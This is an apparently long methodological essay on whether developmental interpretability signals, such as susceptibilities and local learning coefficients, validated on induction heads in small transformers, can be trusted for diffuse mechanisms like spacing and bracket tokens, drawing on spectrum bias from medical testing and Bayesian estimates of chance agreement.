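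Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal gradually instead of just removing it. In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test responded this way, and all seven opposed the signal.

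The explanations have different implications for developmental signals. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A single head's susceptibility could fail to distinguish them for the same reason. A counterweight is active in the intact model, so there would at least be an effect for a susceptibility to measure.

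In either case, a null result from removing one head does not refute a developmental signal. But if researchers could attribute every null result to compensation, no experiment could count against the signal, so claims about diffuse mechanisms need tests that could show them to be false.

### Better checks for diffuse mechanisms

#### Joint ablation

One such test is to remove several heads together. Gong and colleagues start with a set of heads already thought to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first from the intact model and then from the model without the initial set, and look for heads whose effect grows. Removing a dormant backup head should have little effect the first time and a large effect the second.

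This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best standard method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, so general disruption does not explain the result.

That control is essential, because removing enough heads will damage almost any behaviour. If a developmental signal links a group of tokens to several heads, removing those heads together should harm the model's predictions of those tokens more than removing comparable sets of heads does, and more than it harms predictions of other tokens. The three-million-weight model has only 16 heads, so all 65,536 combinations can be tested.

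#### Changing the represented variable

Experimenters can also change the quantity that the mechanism is supposed to compute, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. This doesn't require a complete list of heads, because the intervention acts on their combined output. It also tests a more specific prediction than ablation does. The probability of a newline should rise and fall with the count, and the change should occur where the next word no longer fits.

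The main difficulty is guessing the variable and finding the directions that represent it. If a substitution fails, the guess could be wrong, the directions could be incomplete, or the model could store the same information elsewhere. For runs of spaces, the obvious variable is run length. Experimenters could repeat the patching test on indented code, patching in average activations for each length instead of the outputs of suspected heads.

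## Whether induction heads are a representative test case

Induction depends on a handful of heads, whereas line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on many. The response to runs of spaces may also depend on many. If developmental signals work mainly for mechanisms like induction, their success there is a poor guide to whether they will work for other token groups. There is still a serious argument, starting from the formula itself, for carrying the result over.

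### The case for carrying the result over

A susceptibility is calculated from only a component, a token in context and the losses, and its definition does not refer to induction. A prefix-matching score, by contrast, measures the attention pattern of an induction head, so it could not have found a bracket head. PC2 separated the induction heads from the others even though the susceptibility calculation is general-purpose and was not designed to find them.

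Baker and colleagues show that the same formula becomes a Bayesian influence function if we replace the component's loss change with the loss on a test example. This function measures how giving one training example more weight affects the prediction on another example.

Baker and colleagues' theory is just as general. Like the mode decomposition, it builds susceptibilities from patterns in the text and each head's response to them, and those patterns could include closing brackets and runs of spaces as well as induction. The derivation covers changes that alter which tokens follow a context but not how common the context is.

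A pattern need not have its own mechanism. Researchers also have to infer the strengths of the patterns and the heads' responses from the response matrix, and many different sets of strengths and responses would produce the same matrix. Baker and colleagues therefore expect principal components to recover combinations of patterns at best. The theory allows brackets and spaces to affect the matrix, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can identify a mechanism from it.

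The other argument is that scientists normally test instruments this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* lists calibration, in which an apparatus reproduces known phenomena, among the ways to validate an observation when no other type of apparatus is available. A chemist with a new kind of spectrometer might first try it on a substance with a known spectrum. If we trusted instruments only on the samples used to check them, we could not use them to discover anything. The signals could also have missed the induction heads, and then we would have had little reason to trust them elsewhere.

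Calibration works best when the known sample is clearly a good substitute for the unknown one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin argues that the early search for gravitational waves was atypical of physics in this respect. Physicists had no confirmed wave on which to test a detector, so they had to decide whether a surrogate signal was similar enough. Token groups for spaces present the same difficulty, because nobody knows what the susceptibilities of a space-counting mechanism should look like.

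### A case chosen because its answer was known

Researchers tested the signals on induction because they already knew which heads to expect. Any calibration needs a known answer, and the known mechanisms are the ones that attention patterns, ablation and patching could reveal. These methods work best when only a few components matter, so the known mechanisms are not a random sample of all mechanisms. Success on induction is therefore weaker evidence that the signals recover most mechanisms, though this doesn't affect the result for induction itself.

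The choice of tokens was even narrower, because Baker and colleagues' definition of an induction pattern excludes spaces, newlines and common punctuation marks. The known sample therefore could not have included most of the tokens in the spacing fin.

In defence of the choice, researchers had settled on induction as a standard example before anyone computed a susceptibility, so they did not select it as the best of several results. Known cases can also produce disappointing results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also chose a known mechanism to test cross-layer transcoders, which describe a model's MLP layers as a set of sparse features. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had identified MLP neurons that favour later years, so the task suited the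 method well.

Even so, the match was only partial. Goodfire found features that favoured large numbers, but one of the most influential did so almost regardless of the starting year. Another favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. An easy case can therefore still expose problems, so passing one is some evidence for a method.

### How abruptness, frequency and concentration help

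Induction heads form fairly abruptly, which makes timing agreement easier to establish. A mechanism that grew slowly throughout training would have no clear moment for comparing the signal with another measure. This limits what we can infer about other mechanisms from the timing results, but the limit doesn't apply to PC2, because Baker and colleagues computed it at a single checkpoint near the end of training.

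Induction patterns are also common, so they contribute many rows to the response matrix, and errors in individual rows tend to cancel. Success with induction is therefore weaker evidence that developmental signals can be trusted for rare groups, such as the clusters in Pythia-14M that have fewer than 100 members among 780,000 sampled tokens.

Spaces do not have this problem. Baker and colleagues counted about 43,000 single-space tokens in a sample of 163,000 tokens of computer code. In heads 0:0 and 0:1, the single-space token contributed roughly ten times as much negative susceptibility as the next most important token.

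The concentration of induction in a few heads matters more, because most of the analyses look for differences between heads. Suppose a mechanism shifts the susceptibilities of eight heads by −0.8 in total. The table shows how much variation between heads remains after we subtract the average shift:

| How the heads share the shift | Average shift | Sum of squared differences from the average |
|---|---|---|
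| Two heads at −0.4, six at zero | −0.1 | 0.24 |
| Four heads at −0.15, four at −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Eight heads at −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The total shift is the same in every row, but the contrast between heads is twelve times smaller in the second row than in the first, and zero in the third. Gordon and colleagues subtract each token's average before clustering, so their method would miss a mechanism spread perfectly evenly across heads. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, such a mechanism would become part of PC1, which is nearly uniform across heads, and would be hard to separate from everything else in that component.

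Of the selection effects, this is the most serious for the spacing fin, which *Embryology* describes as "not obviously encoded by a small subset of heads". A real mechanism is unlikely to be spread perfectly evenly across heads, though. The heads must respond to the fin somewhat differently, because it separates from other spacing tokens in the drawings. But its contrast is small, and the success of PC2 is limited evidence that researchers can interpret such contrasts correctly.

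### Models and settings inherited from induction research

Baker and colleagues used a two-layer transformer without MLPs, as earlier studies of induction had. Two layers are the minimum for the standard induction circuit, and without MLPs the attention heads have to do most of the computation. Pythia-1B, by contrast, uses several MLPs to keep track of nested brackets. The induction result therefore shows that susceptibilities can distinguish between heads in a model with few other components. It provides less support for token groups in models with MLPs, including Pythia-14M.

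The sampling settings have a similar history. Baker and colleagues took the step size, the pull towards the checkpoint and the influence of the loss from the 2024 study of attention heads, and *Embryology* reused them. They acknowledge that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". Settings that work well for induction could hide a mechanism that responds only to larger or smaller changes in the weights, or exaggerate a group that would be faint under other settings. Comparing the prominence of different groups is therefore risky.

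But inheriting the settings also kept Baker and colleagues from adjusting the sampler until PC2 matched the induction circuit, which would have been a worse problem because the match would then mean very little. For per-token susceptibilities, they did halve the number of draws to 100 and reduce the batch size from 64 to 16, which probably added noise. Repeating the analysis with a range of settings would show whether the groups for brackets and spaces are as stable as PC2.

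### Which results get published

Researchers are more likely to write up a clear match than a failure. If several teams had tried the signals on known circuits and only the successes had appeared, the published record would overstate how reliable the signals are. This possibility weakens any estimate of the signals' success rate, but it gives no reason to doubt a match that recurs in training runs with other seeds. Selection can also occur within a paper. Baker and colleagues chose their coloured text passages by searching by hand for representative examples, so the passages illustrate the method but don't show how often it gives such clear results.

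The literature does contain unwelcome findings, such as the negligible correlations with ablation and the less clear match for brackets that Baker and colleagues reported. Such openness is reassuring, but the main result of their paper was a clear success. A study in which susceptibilities missed a known circuit altogether would have no such success to report, and we don't know whether anyone has run one and left it unpublished.

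### Spectrum bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the problem of easy test cases for decades. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests were introduced with optimism but later proved useless. They found that studies could overstate a test's accuracy if they included too narrow a range of patients with the disease or of people without it, a problem that became known as spectrum bias.

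It often arises when researchers recruit people with and without a disease separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that such studies tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than that of the patients doctors usually see. A pregnancy test, for instance, would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

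Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Another tests the general population. The test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If a doctor then tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are infected, the two studies lead to different expectations:

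| | Clear-cut patients | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Infected patients who test positive | 97 | 72 |
| Uninfected patients who test positive | 27 | 72 |
| Chance that a positive result is correct | 78% | 50% |

A doctor who relied on the first study would expect about four in five positive results to be correct, when only half would be. Most of the difference comes from the lower specificity. If only the sensitivity fell, 73 per cent of positive results would still be correct, compared with 57 per cent if only the specificity fell.

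The same effect occurs in real tests. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) evaluated COVID-19 antibody tests on samples from 856 people, then repeated the analysis without 241 borderline samples. The sensitivity of three tests rose from 93.9 to 100, 85.3 to 95.9 and 89.2 to 98.2 per cent, while their specificity rose by less than 0.3 percentage points. They chose the exclusion rule in advance and ran the comparison only once, so they did not search for a dramatic example.

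### Localised and diffuse mechanisms

Testing a developmental signal on induction heads is like trying a diagnostic test on patients with clear-cut disease, because the induction mechanism is localised. Diffuse mechanisms are more like borderline cases, since they may produce little contrast between heads. A method that reliably finds localised mechanisms could therefore miss many diffuse ones.

The standard used to judge the signals may hide this problem. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* explains that a restrictive reference standard can make a test look more sensitive, particularly if the test and the standard are correlated. Ablating single heads is a restrictive standard because it works best on localised mechanisms. The components after PC1 also favour localised mechanisms, so both methods could miss the same diffuse ones, and those misses would never be counted as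 failures.

For brackets and spaces, however, the main worry is false positives rather than missed mechanisms, because the signals have already placed those tokens in groups. Whether these positive results are correct depends heavily on specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that conditions similar to the target disease can cause false positives. For example, a blood marker for heart failure may also be high in people with kidney failure. Regularities in the text could similarly cause false positives for token groups if they make tokens respond alike without a dedicated mechanism.

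The analogy has important limits:

- The medical example has 60 controls without the disease, but induction is a single positive case. Its four seeds are more like four patients with the same obvious infection than a varied sample. Induction therefore provides no estimate of how often the signals produce a group when there is no mechanism.
- A borderline patient is nearly healthy, but a diffuse mechanism can be as real and important as a localised one. Mechanisms also differ in more ways than a single scale of severity can capture.
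- Diffuse structure does not always produce a weak signal. PC1 involves every head, yet it is by far the largest component. Whether a mechanism is borderline depends partly on which analysis researchers use.

Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that a test can look more accurate than it is if the people interpreting it already know the diagnosis, or if the people making the diagnosis already know the test result. Baker and colleagues knew which heads were induction heads when they interpreted PC2. Their knowledge could not have changed the loadings, which came from a fixed calculation, but it could have affected which component they linked to the circuit and how they treated the unexpected current-token head.

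### What calibration needs in order to transfer

An instrument checked on known samples can work on unknown samples that differ in almost every other way, provided both have the property it responds to. A kitchen scale checked with brass weights also works for flour, because it responds to weight, which both have. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* reports that some medical authors have concluded that a test's accuracy depends on so many factors that it is "unpredictable". If that were true of every instrument, calibration would be pointless.

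Susceptibilities depend on how losses change together when the weights move. Losses change together within each group of tokens (induction patterns, brackets and spaces), so the calibration supports the modest conclusion that the model responds to each group in a characteristic way. To conclude that each group has its own mechanism, we also need to know that the response has the same kind of cause as it does for induction, where identifiable heads perform a computation that helps predict the tokens.

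In an example from Baker and colleagues, the token "to" has two distinct ranges of susceptibility for head 0:0 in scientific papers. The values are mostly positive when "to" is an ordinary English word and negative when it is part of a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The head's response therefore depends on context. But the preceding backslash would be enough to tell the two uses apart, so the response need not come from anything as complex as an induction circuit.

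#### Closing brackets

Brackets come closest to meeting the condition. Baker and colleagues used the same model, sampler and analysis as for induction, and head 1:5 is a localised component with an established role in closing brackets. We can therefore reasonably carry some confidence over from induction to the link between PC3 and this head. The whole token group meets the condition less clearly, since it includes every closing bracket, whether or not it matches an earlier one.

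#### Runs of spaces

The results for spaces come from the same model and sampler as those for induction, and spaces are common enough to produce a strong signal, but evidence of a similar cause is missing. A strong response from a particular head is not enough to establish one. In computer code, the average susceptibility of head 0:1 to the space token is −1.89, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. But head 0:1 is a previous-token head in the induction circuit, and it was not among the four heads that the 2024 study linked to spacing. Its strong response could be a side effect of its other function.

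#### Formatting marks

The clusters of asterisks, underscores and other formatting marks in Pythia-14M are furthest from the original calibration, because both the model and the method of analysis are different. Baker and colleagues are rightly modest about how far their own result extends. They present it as validation that "simple data analysis, in simple models, reveals simple patterns", and leave open whether more complex analysis can reveal complex structure in larger models.

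A known mechanism more like the unknown ones would make a better calibration sample. For runs of spaces, one candidate is the small transformer Chaudhari trained to break lines, because researchers already know its counting mechanism and can disrupt it. If susceptibilities grouped its tokens by character count, and the grouping disappeared in a version that had not learned to count, the case for interpreting the spacing fin as a counter would be much stronger.

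## How often signals and interventions agree, and how often chance would do it

Success on induction heads would justify more trust in developmental signals if those signals had usually agreed with independent evidence about other mechanisms. The table lists the comparisons made so far, and its last column shows whether researchers stated a prediction before they ran the test.

| Behaviour | Signal | Independent evidence | Agreement | Prediction first? |
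|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, small transformer | PC2 of susceptibilities | Attention scores, ablation | Component: clear in four seeds | No |
| Induction over training | Average induction susceptibility | Attention scores, K-composition | Timing: approximate | No |
| Division of work between the two induction heads | LLC of each head on code | Ablation | Timing and kind of text: good | Yes |
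| Induction after retraining | PC2 scores used as training weights | Attention scores | Direction of change: good | Yes |
| Individual tokens, heads 0:0 and 1:2 | Per-token susceptibility | Ablation | Token: negligible | No |
| Closing brackets | PC3 of susceptibilities | Ablation | Component: partial | No |
| Nested brackets | LLC of each head | Path patching | Timing: good | Yes |
| Runs of spaces | Spacing fin | No ablation or patching | Untested | No |
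| Parenthesis classifier | Susceptibility gap | Accuracy on new strings | Direction of change: good, though one of two LLC predictions failed | Yes |
| 510 clusters, Pythia-14M | Susceptibility clusters | Autoencoder features in another model | No intervention | No |
| Bracket circuit, Pythia-1B | Fisher trace, LLC estimates | Ablation, patching | Timing: mostly a shared trend | No, the circuit came first |
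| Line breaks | Gradient cluster | Interventions in another model | Same behaviour only | Cluster came first but predicted no mechanism |

The predictions behind the "yes" entries differ in how likely they were to be right by chance. In their 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues found that heads 1:6 and 1:7 ended training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but that 1:6 had a significantly higher LLC on code. They predicted that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code, and the ablation examples supported this. However, a random choice between the two heads would have been right half the time.

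*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers detect transitions after training and then match them to known events. It adds that nobody has yet demonstrated that they can predict a transition before it occurs. The table is consistent with this. Two of its four "yes" entries are predictions about further tests on a model that had already finished training. The other two, the retraining experiments, come closer to advance prediction because Wang and Murfet predicted how new models would develop, but they were steering towards or away from structures they already knew. None of the four entries began with a token group whose mechanism was unknown.

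### Why the table gives no base rate

An overall success rate would mean very little, because the rows use different signals and different standards of agreement. Eight of the twelve also come from the same small transformer or retrained copies of it. Only the PC2 and PC3 rows test whether susceptibilities pick out heads that researchers had already linked to a behaviour, and whether PC3 succeeded is a matter of judgement.

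Suppose we count induction as one success in one trial. Let *r* be the unknown share of mechanisms for which the signal succeeds, and suppose that every value of *r* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. After *k* successes in *k* independent trials, the probability that the true rate is at most *r* is

$$P(\text{rate}\le r)=r^{\,k+1}$$

With a uniform prior and one success, the probability that the signal works for less than a fraction *r* of mechanisms is *r*². Setting this to 0.05 gives *r* = √0.05, or about 0.22, so there is a 5 per cent probability that the signal works for fewer than about 22 per cent of mechanisms. The average estimate is 0.67, but it was already 0.5 before the success.

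The lower limit depends heavily on what we count as a trial:

| What we count | Successes | 5th percentile of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Induction only | 1 of 1 | 0.22 |
| Induction, with brackets as a failure | 1 of 2 | 0.14 |
| Induction, with brackets as a success | 2 of 2 | 0.37 |
| Each induction seed separately | 4 of 4 | 0.55 |

The last row is the most misleading, mainly because all four seeds share the same mechanism. They also share an architecture, a tokenizer, a training text and a set of sampling choices. If the signal works for induction but fails for diffuse mechanisms, it will succeed on all four seeds, and the other three will add no information about diffuse mechanisms beyond what the first provided.

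Statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with an effective sample size. If *n* trials have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.8, four seeds are worth 1.2 trials, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth exactly one. Nobody can estimate ρ for success across mechanisms without testing several mechanisms. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues do report that the same kinds of token tend to appear in the same parts of the drawing in all four seeds, so the seeds have a great deal in common.

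The same problem arises in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues found a positive association between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in ablation effect in 97 per cent of the model's 144 components. But the Fisher traces of different components followed similar paths over training, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs, so the positive results amount to far fewer than 140 independent confirmations.

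#### What a usable count would look like

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides roughly the kind of count needed, but for a different method. That method finds the parts of a circuit shortly after a capability appears, using ablation and attention patterns rather than the loss around the weights. Blind runs recovered the known circuit in 10 of 11 combinations of capability and model size. If those were independent trials, the 5th percentile of the true rate would be 0.66, three times the figure for induction alone.

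Even this count is limited, because it can include the same capability at more than one model size and covers only circuits that earlier research had already found. *The Kinetics of Training* also reports that counting a circuit's parts by ablation is valid only before the mechanism spreads over more of the network.

A similar count for susceptibilities would show how often they recover a mechanism that exists. For spaces and formatting marks, we instead need to know how often a token group corresponds to a mechanism. Estimating that rate would require a sample of token groups that experimenters had investigated regardless of how the groups looked, and no such sample exists.

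### Chance agreement for the induction heads

We can still ask how often a signal with no connection to the circuit would have named the right heads. Baker and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis for each layer. In seed 1, PC2 has positive loadings on three of the eight heads in layer 0 and two of the eight in layer 1. There are 56 ways to choose three heads from eight and 28 ways to choose two. If all choices are equally likely and the layers are independent, the probability of choosing exactly the five circuit heads is

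$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{3}\binom{8}{2}}=\frac{1}{56\times 28}=\frac{1}{1568}\approx 0.0006$$

The arbitrary sign of a principal component does not affect the result. Reversing the sign leaves the heads in the same two groups, and the groups in each layer differ in size.

Two other assumptions affect the probability more. The calculation takes the number of positive heads in each layer as given, and it counts the current-token head as a correct answer, although the 2024 study's description of the circuit includes only previous-token heads and induction heads. If we require only that the positive heads in layer 0 include the two previous-token heads and that those in layer 1 are the two induction heads, the probability rises to 3/784, or about 1 in 261.

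The calculation also assumes that researchers chose PC2 in advance. If they would have accepted a match in any of the first three components, the original figure rises to at most 3/1568, or 1 in 523. If they could also have picked a different component for each layer, it rises to at most 9/1568, or 1 in 174.

The other seeds remove most of these worries. Seeds 2 and 3 each have two circuit heads in layer 0 and one in layer 1, so the chance of a match is 1 in 224 for each. Seed 4 has three and two, like seed 1. Suppose we treat seed 1 as the case that taught researchers which component to use and which types of head to expect. The probability that the other three would all match by chance is then

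$$\frac{1}{224\times 224\times 1568}\approx\frac{1}{79\ \text{million}}$$

Multiplying the probabilities of a chance match across the four seeds is legitimate because, if PC2 were unrelated to the circuit, the random starting weights would decide separately in each seed which heads played which role. Each seed therefore tests separately whether the match is luck, although together they count as roughly one trial for estimating how often the method would succeed on other mechanisms.

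A match that is very unlikely to happen by chance also doesn't show that the circuit caused it, because some other property of the heads could have separated them in the same way. In layer 1, for example, the 2024 study found that heads with low LLCs tend to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with high LLCs memorise many common sequences. A component that only sorted heads by complexity would therefore tend to separate the induction heads in every seed.

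In seed 1, the bracket head 1:5 falls on the opposite side of PC2 from the induction heads, even though it also follows a simple rule, which counts against complexity as the full explanation. The example still shows why rejecting chance is only a first step.

### Chance agreement for brackets

The number of bracket heads needs checking first, because the calculation depends on it. The automatic classification in the 2024 study identifies three: 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. All three are among the five heads with positive loadings on PC3. If PC3 had picked five of the model's 16 heads at random, the probability of including all three would be

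$$\frac{\binom{13}{2}}{\binom{16}{5}}=\frac{78}{4368}=\frac{1}{56}\approx 0.018$$

Baker and colleagues interpreted three components, and a match at either end of a component might have seemed meaningful. If this gave them six sets of five heads in which to notice the bracket heads, the probability of a chance match in at least one set is at most the sum of the six probabilities, which is 6/56, or about 0.11.

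The result is sensitive to the details:

| Assumption | One set of heads | Six sets, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Three bracket heads, both layers pooled | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Three bracket heads, number in each layer fixed | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| Only 0:7 and 1:5, both layers pooled | 0.083 | 0.50 |

Fixing the number in each layer matches the analysis better, since each layer had its own PC3. Dropping 1:3 is also defensible, because that head mainly completes word pairs. With two bracket heads, six attempts could produce a match by chance up to half the time.

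A looser rule would make chance matches even more likely. PC3 has eleven heads on its negative side, so three heads picked at random would all fall there 29 per cent of the time. If researchers had counted a match whenever the three heads fell on the same side of zero, a single component would have had a 31 per cent chance of matching at random.

These figures don't account for the choice among six kinds of token, which made a chance match more likely. They also leave out the prominence of closing brackets among the PC3 tokens in both layers, which makes a link to brackets more plausible than the head loadings alone do. Even so, a chance match here would not be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas for induction it would be.

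### Chance agreement in timing

Timing agreement is much more likely to happen by chance. The induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000, a stage that covers 17 per cent of training. A signal with one abrupt change at a random step would therefore change during that stage about one time in six. A signal with several abrupt changes would be more likely to have one there.

On a logarithmic scale, which many plots of these models use, the stage still takes up about 17 per cent of the range from step 900 to step 50,000. The exact position of a peak is harder to match by chance, so the LLC curves of the two induction heads are better evidence about timing than the rise in induction susceptibility.

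### Updating on the induction result

Ruling out chance for induction leaves open how widely the signal works. A small Bayesian calculation separates these matters. Consider three hypotheses:

- **Noise:** the signal has no systematic connection to mechanisms.
- **Localised only:** it tracks mechanisms that depend on a few identifiable components, and usually misses diffuse ones.
- **General:** it tracks both kinds.

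Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one third. Its posterior probability is that prior times the probability of the induction result under the hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products for all three. The likelihood under noise, 0.001, is the chance figure of 1/1568 rounded up. The other two likelihoods are illustrative and allow for occasional failures, such as poor sampling.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of success on induction | Posterior |
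|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Localised only | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| General | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The result nearly rules out the noise hypothesis. The probability of the general hypothesis rises from 0.33 to 0.53, but nearly all of that increase comes from the drop in the probability of noise. The general hypothesis's odds relative to the localised-only hypothesis move only from 1:1 to 9:8, because both predicted success on induction.

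A test on a mechanism known to be diffuse would be far more informative. Suppose the signal has a 0.15 probability of passing if it tracks only localised mechanisms and a 0.7 probability if it tracks mechanisms generally. The signal is now so unlikely to be noise that the exact probability of noise passing the test hardly matters.

| Result of the diffuse test | Localised only | General |
|---|---|---|
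| Before the test | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pass | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Fail | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the general hypothesis by 4.7, compared with 1.1 for the induction result. The 4.7 figure assumes a demanding test. If the chance of passing were 0.4 under the localised-only hypothesis and 0.6 under the general one, a pass would raise the probability of the general hypothesis only to 0.63.

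#### Which numbers matter

The posteriors after induction respond very differently to different assumptions:

| Change | Noise | Localised only | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Noise succeeds with probability 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Likelihoods of 0.95 for localised only and 0.8 for general | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Priors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
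| Four seeds treated as independent trials | Below 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

If noise were about a hundred times more likely to match the circuit, the relative odds of the other two hypotheses would barely change. Those odds depend much more on the prior. Someone who initially thought the localised-only hypothesis was six times as likely as the general one would still think it more than five times as likely after the induction result.

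The last row shows the problem with counting seeds as mechanisms. Raising 0.8 and 0.9 to the fourth power turns a slight difference between two invented likelihoods into a noticeable preference for the general hypothesis, without any evidence about a diffuse mechanism.

The closest thing so far to a test on a diffuse mechanism involves eight layer 0 heads in Pythia-1B that can compensate for one another. Ji and colleagues' theory correctly predicted that the sum of the heads' separate geometric measures would not track the effect of removing them together. They also estimated one LLC for all eight heads. At the final checkpoint it was 3.90, which is 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate estimates, whereas removing the heads together does far more damage than would be expected from removing each one separately. The joint estimate therefore didn't reveal the heads' redundancy either.

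This is weak evidence against the general hypothesis. The result concerns LLC estimates rather than susceptibilities, so even someone who holds the general view of susceptibilities might have expected it. If we give the result a probability of 0.85 under the localised-only hypothesis and 0.6 under the general one, the probability of the general hypothesis falls from 0.53 to 0.44.

#### A missing hypothesis

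The three hypotheses leave out the possibility that token groups reflect regularities in the text rather than dedicated mechanisms. A signal that responds to such regularities could still distinguish the induction heads and pass a test on a diffuse mechanism.

Suppose we add this as a fourth hypothesis, give all four equal priors, and assign it the same likelihoods as the general hypothesis, 0.9 for induction and 0.7 for the diffuse test. After success on both, the localised-only hypothesis has a probability of 0.09, and the general and text-regularity hypotheses have 0.46 each. More successes on known mechanisms would not separate these two. That would require a clear regularity in the text for which researchers have good evidence that the model has no dedicated mechanism. If the signal still produced a group there, the text-regularity hypothesis would become more probable.

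## What a successful prediction about a new mechanism would look like

An out-of-sample prediction could test whether an unexplained token group reflects a mechanism of its own. Researchers would use a developmental signal to predict the results of interventions on such a group in a model that wasn't used to develop the method, and other people would then carry out the interventions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for susceptibilities or LLCs, but several studies have tried parts of it.

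### Predicting when induction heads emerge

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted how long a model must train before induction heads appear. They trained transformers on a billion tokens each, varying the context size (the number of tokens in a sequence) and the batch size (the number of sequences the model reads before each update of its weights). They took the emergence point to be the first bend in the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score. They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models, with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

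$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.369}\,C^{-0.616}$$

*U* is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues ran some configurations three times, which shows how close the formula comes:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
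| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 |

The reported correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens overstates the formula's accuracy. It was calculated on the same models used to fit the formula. The number of tokens is also the number of updates multiplied by the batch and context sizes, so the predicted and observed values share two factors that vary enormously between models, which inflates the correlation. In a fairer test, the formula was fitted to 28 models and used to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance, which is still impressive.

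In a second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text in which they varied how often a token reappeared in a sequence (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. A prediction about how data affect a new mechanism should likewise specify which property of the text matters.

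This work predicts when a mechanism that researchers already knew how to measure will emerge, but not which heads will be involved. The formula may also fail for very long contexts, where finding the right earlier token becomes harder. Its only two inputs are training settings, so it is better seen as a baseline than as a test of a developmental signal. Anyone who claims to predict the emergence of induction heads from an LLC curve should have to do better than this formula.

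### Predicting behaviour on unseen strings

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 parenthesis classifiers. They then tried to predict whether each model would check the nesting or compare the counts on unseen strings, using only its attention on strings like those in training. Wang and Murfet later took their initial models from these classifiers.

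They looked for heads that separate the positions where a string's path is below its starting height from the other positions. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly rejected the badly nested test strings. About a third of the models that mostly rejected these strings had no such head.

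Li and colleagues then compared this rule with two other predictors on models they had held out. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar training settings | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
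| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small. They predicted the rule better than anything inside the network did, except when the test used a combination of layers and weight decay missing from the fitting data. Without the training settings as a baseline, 0.85 would have looked like a clear success for interpretability.

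In the ablations, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of qualifying head then became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Models with the other type became better at it, even though the presence of those heads had predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule. In a second set of 79 models, which turned statements into questions, the relevant heads also predicted the rule, but ablating them changed almost nothing. A correct prediction about behaviour therefore doesn't establish that the components used to make it cause the behaviour, and a test should score prediction and causation separately.

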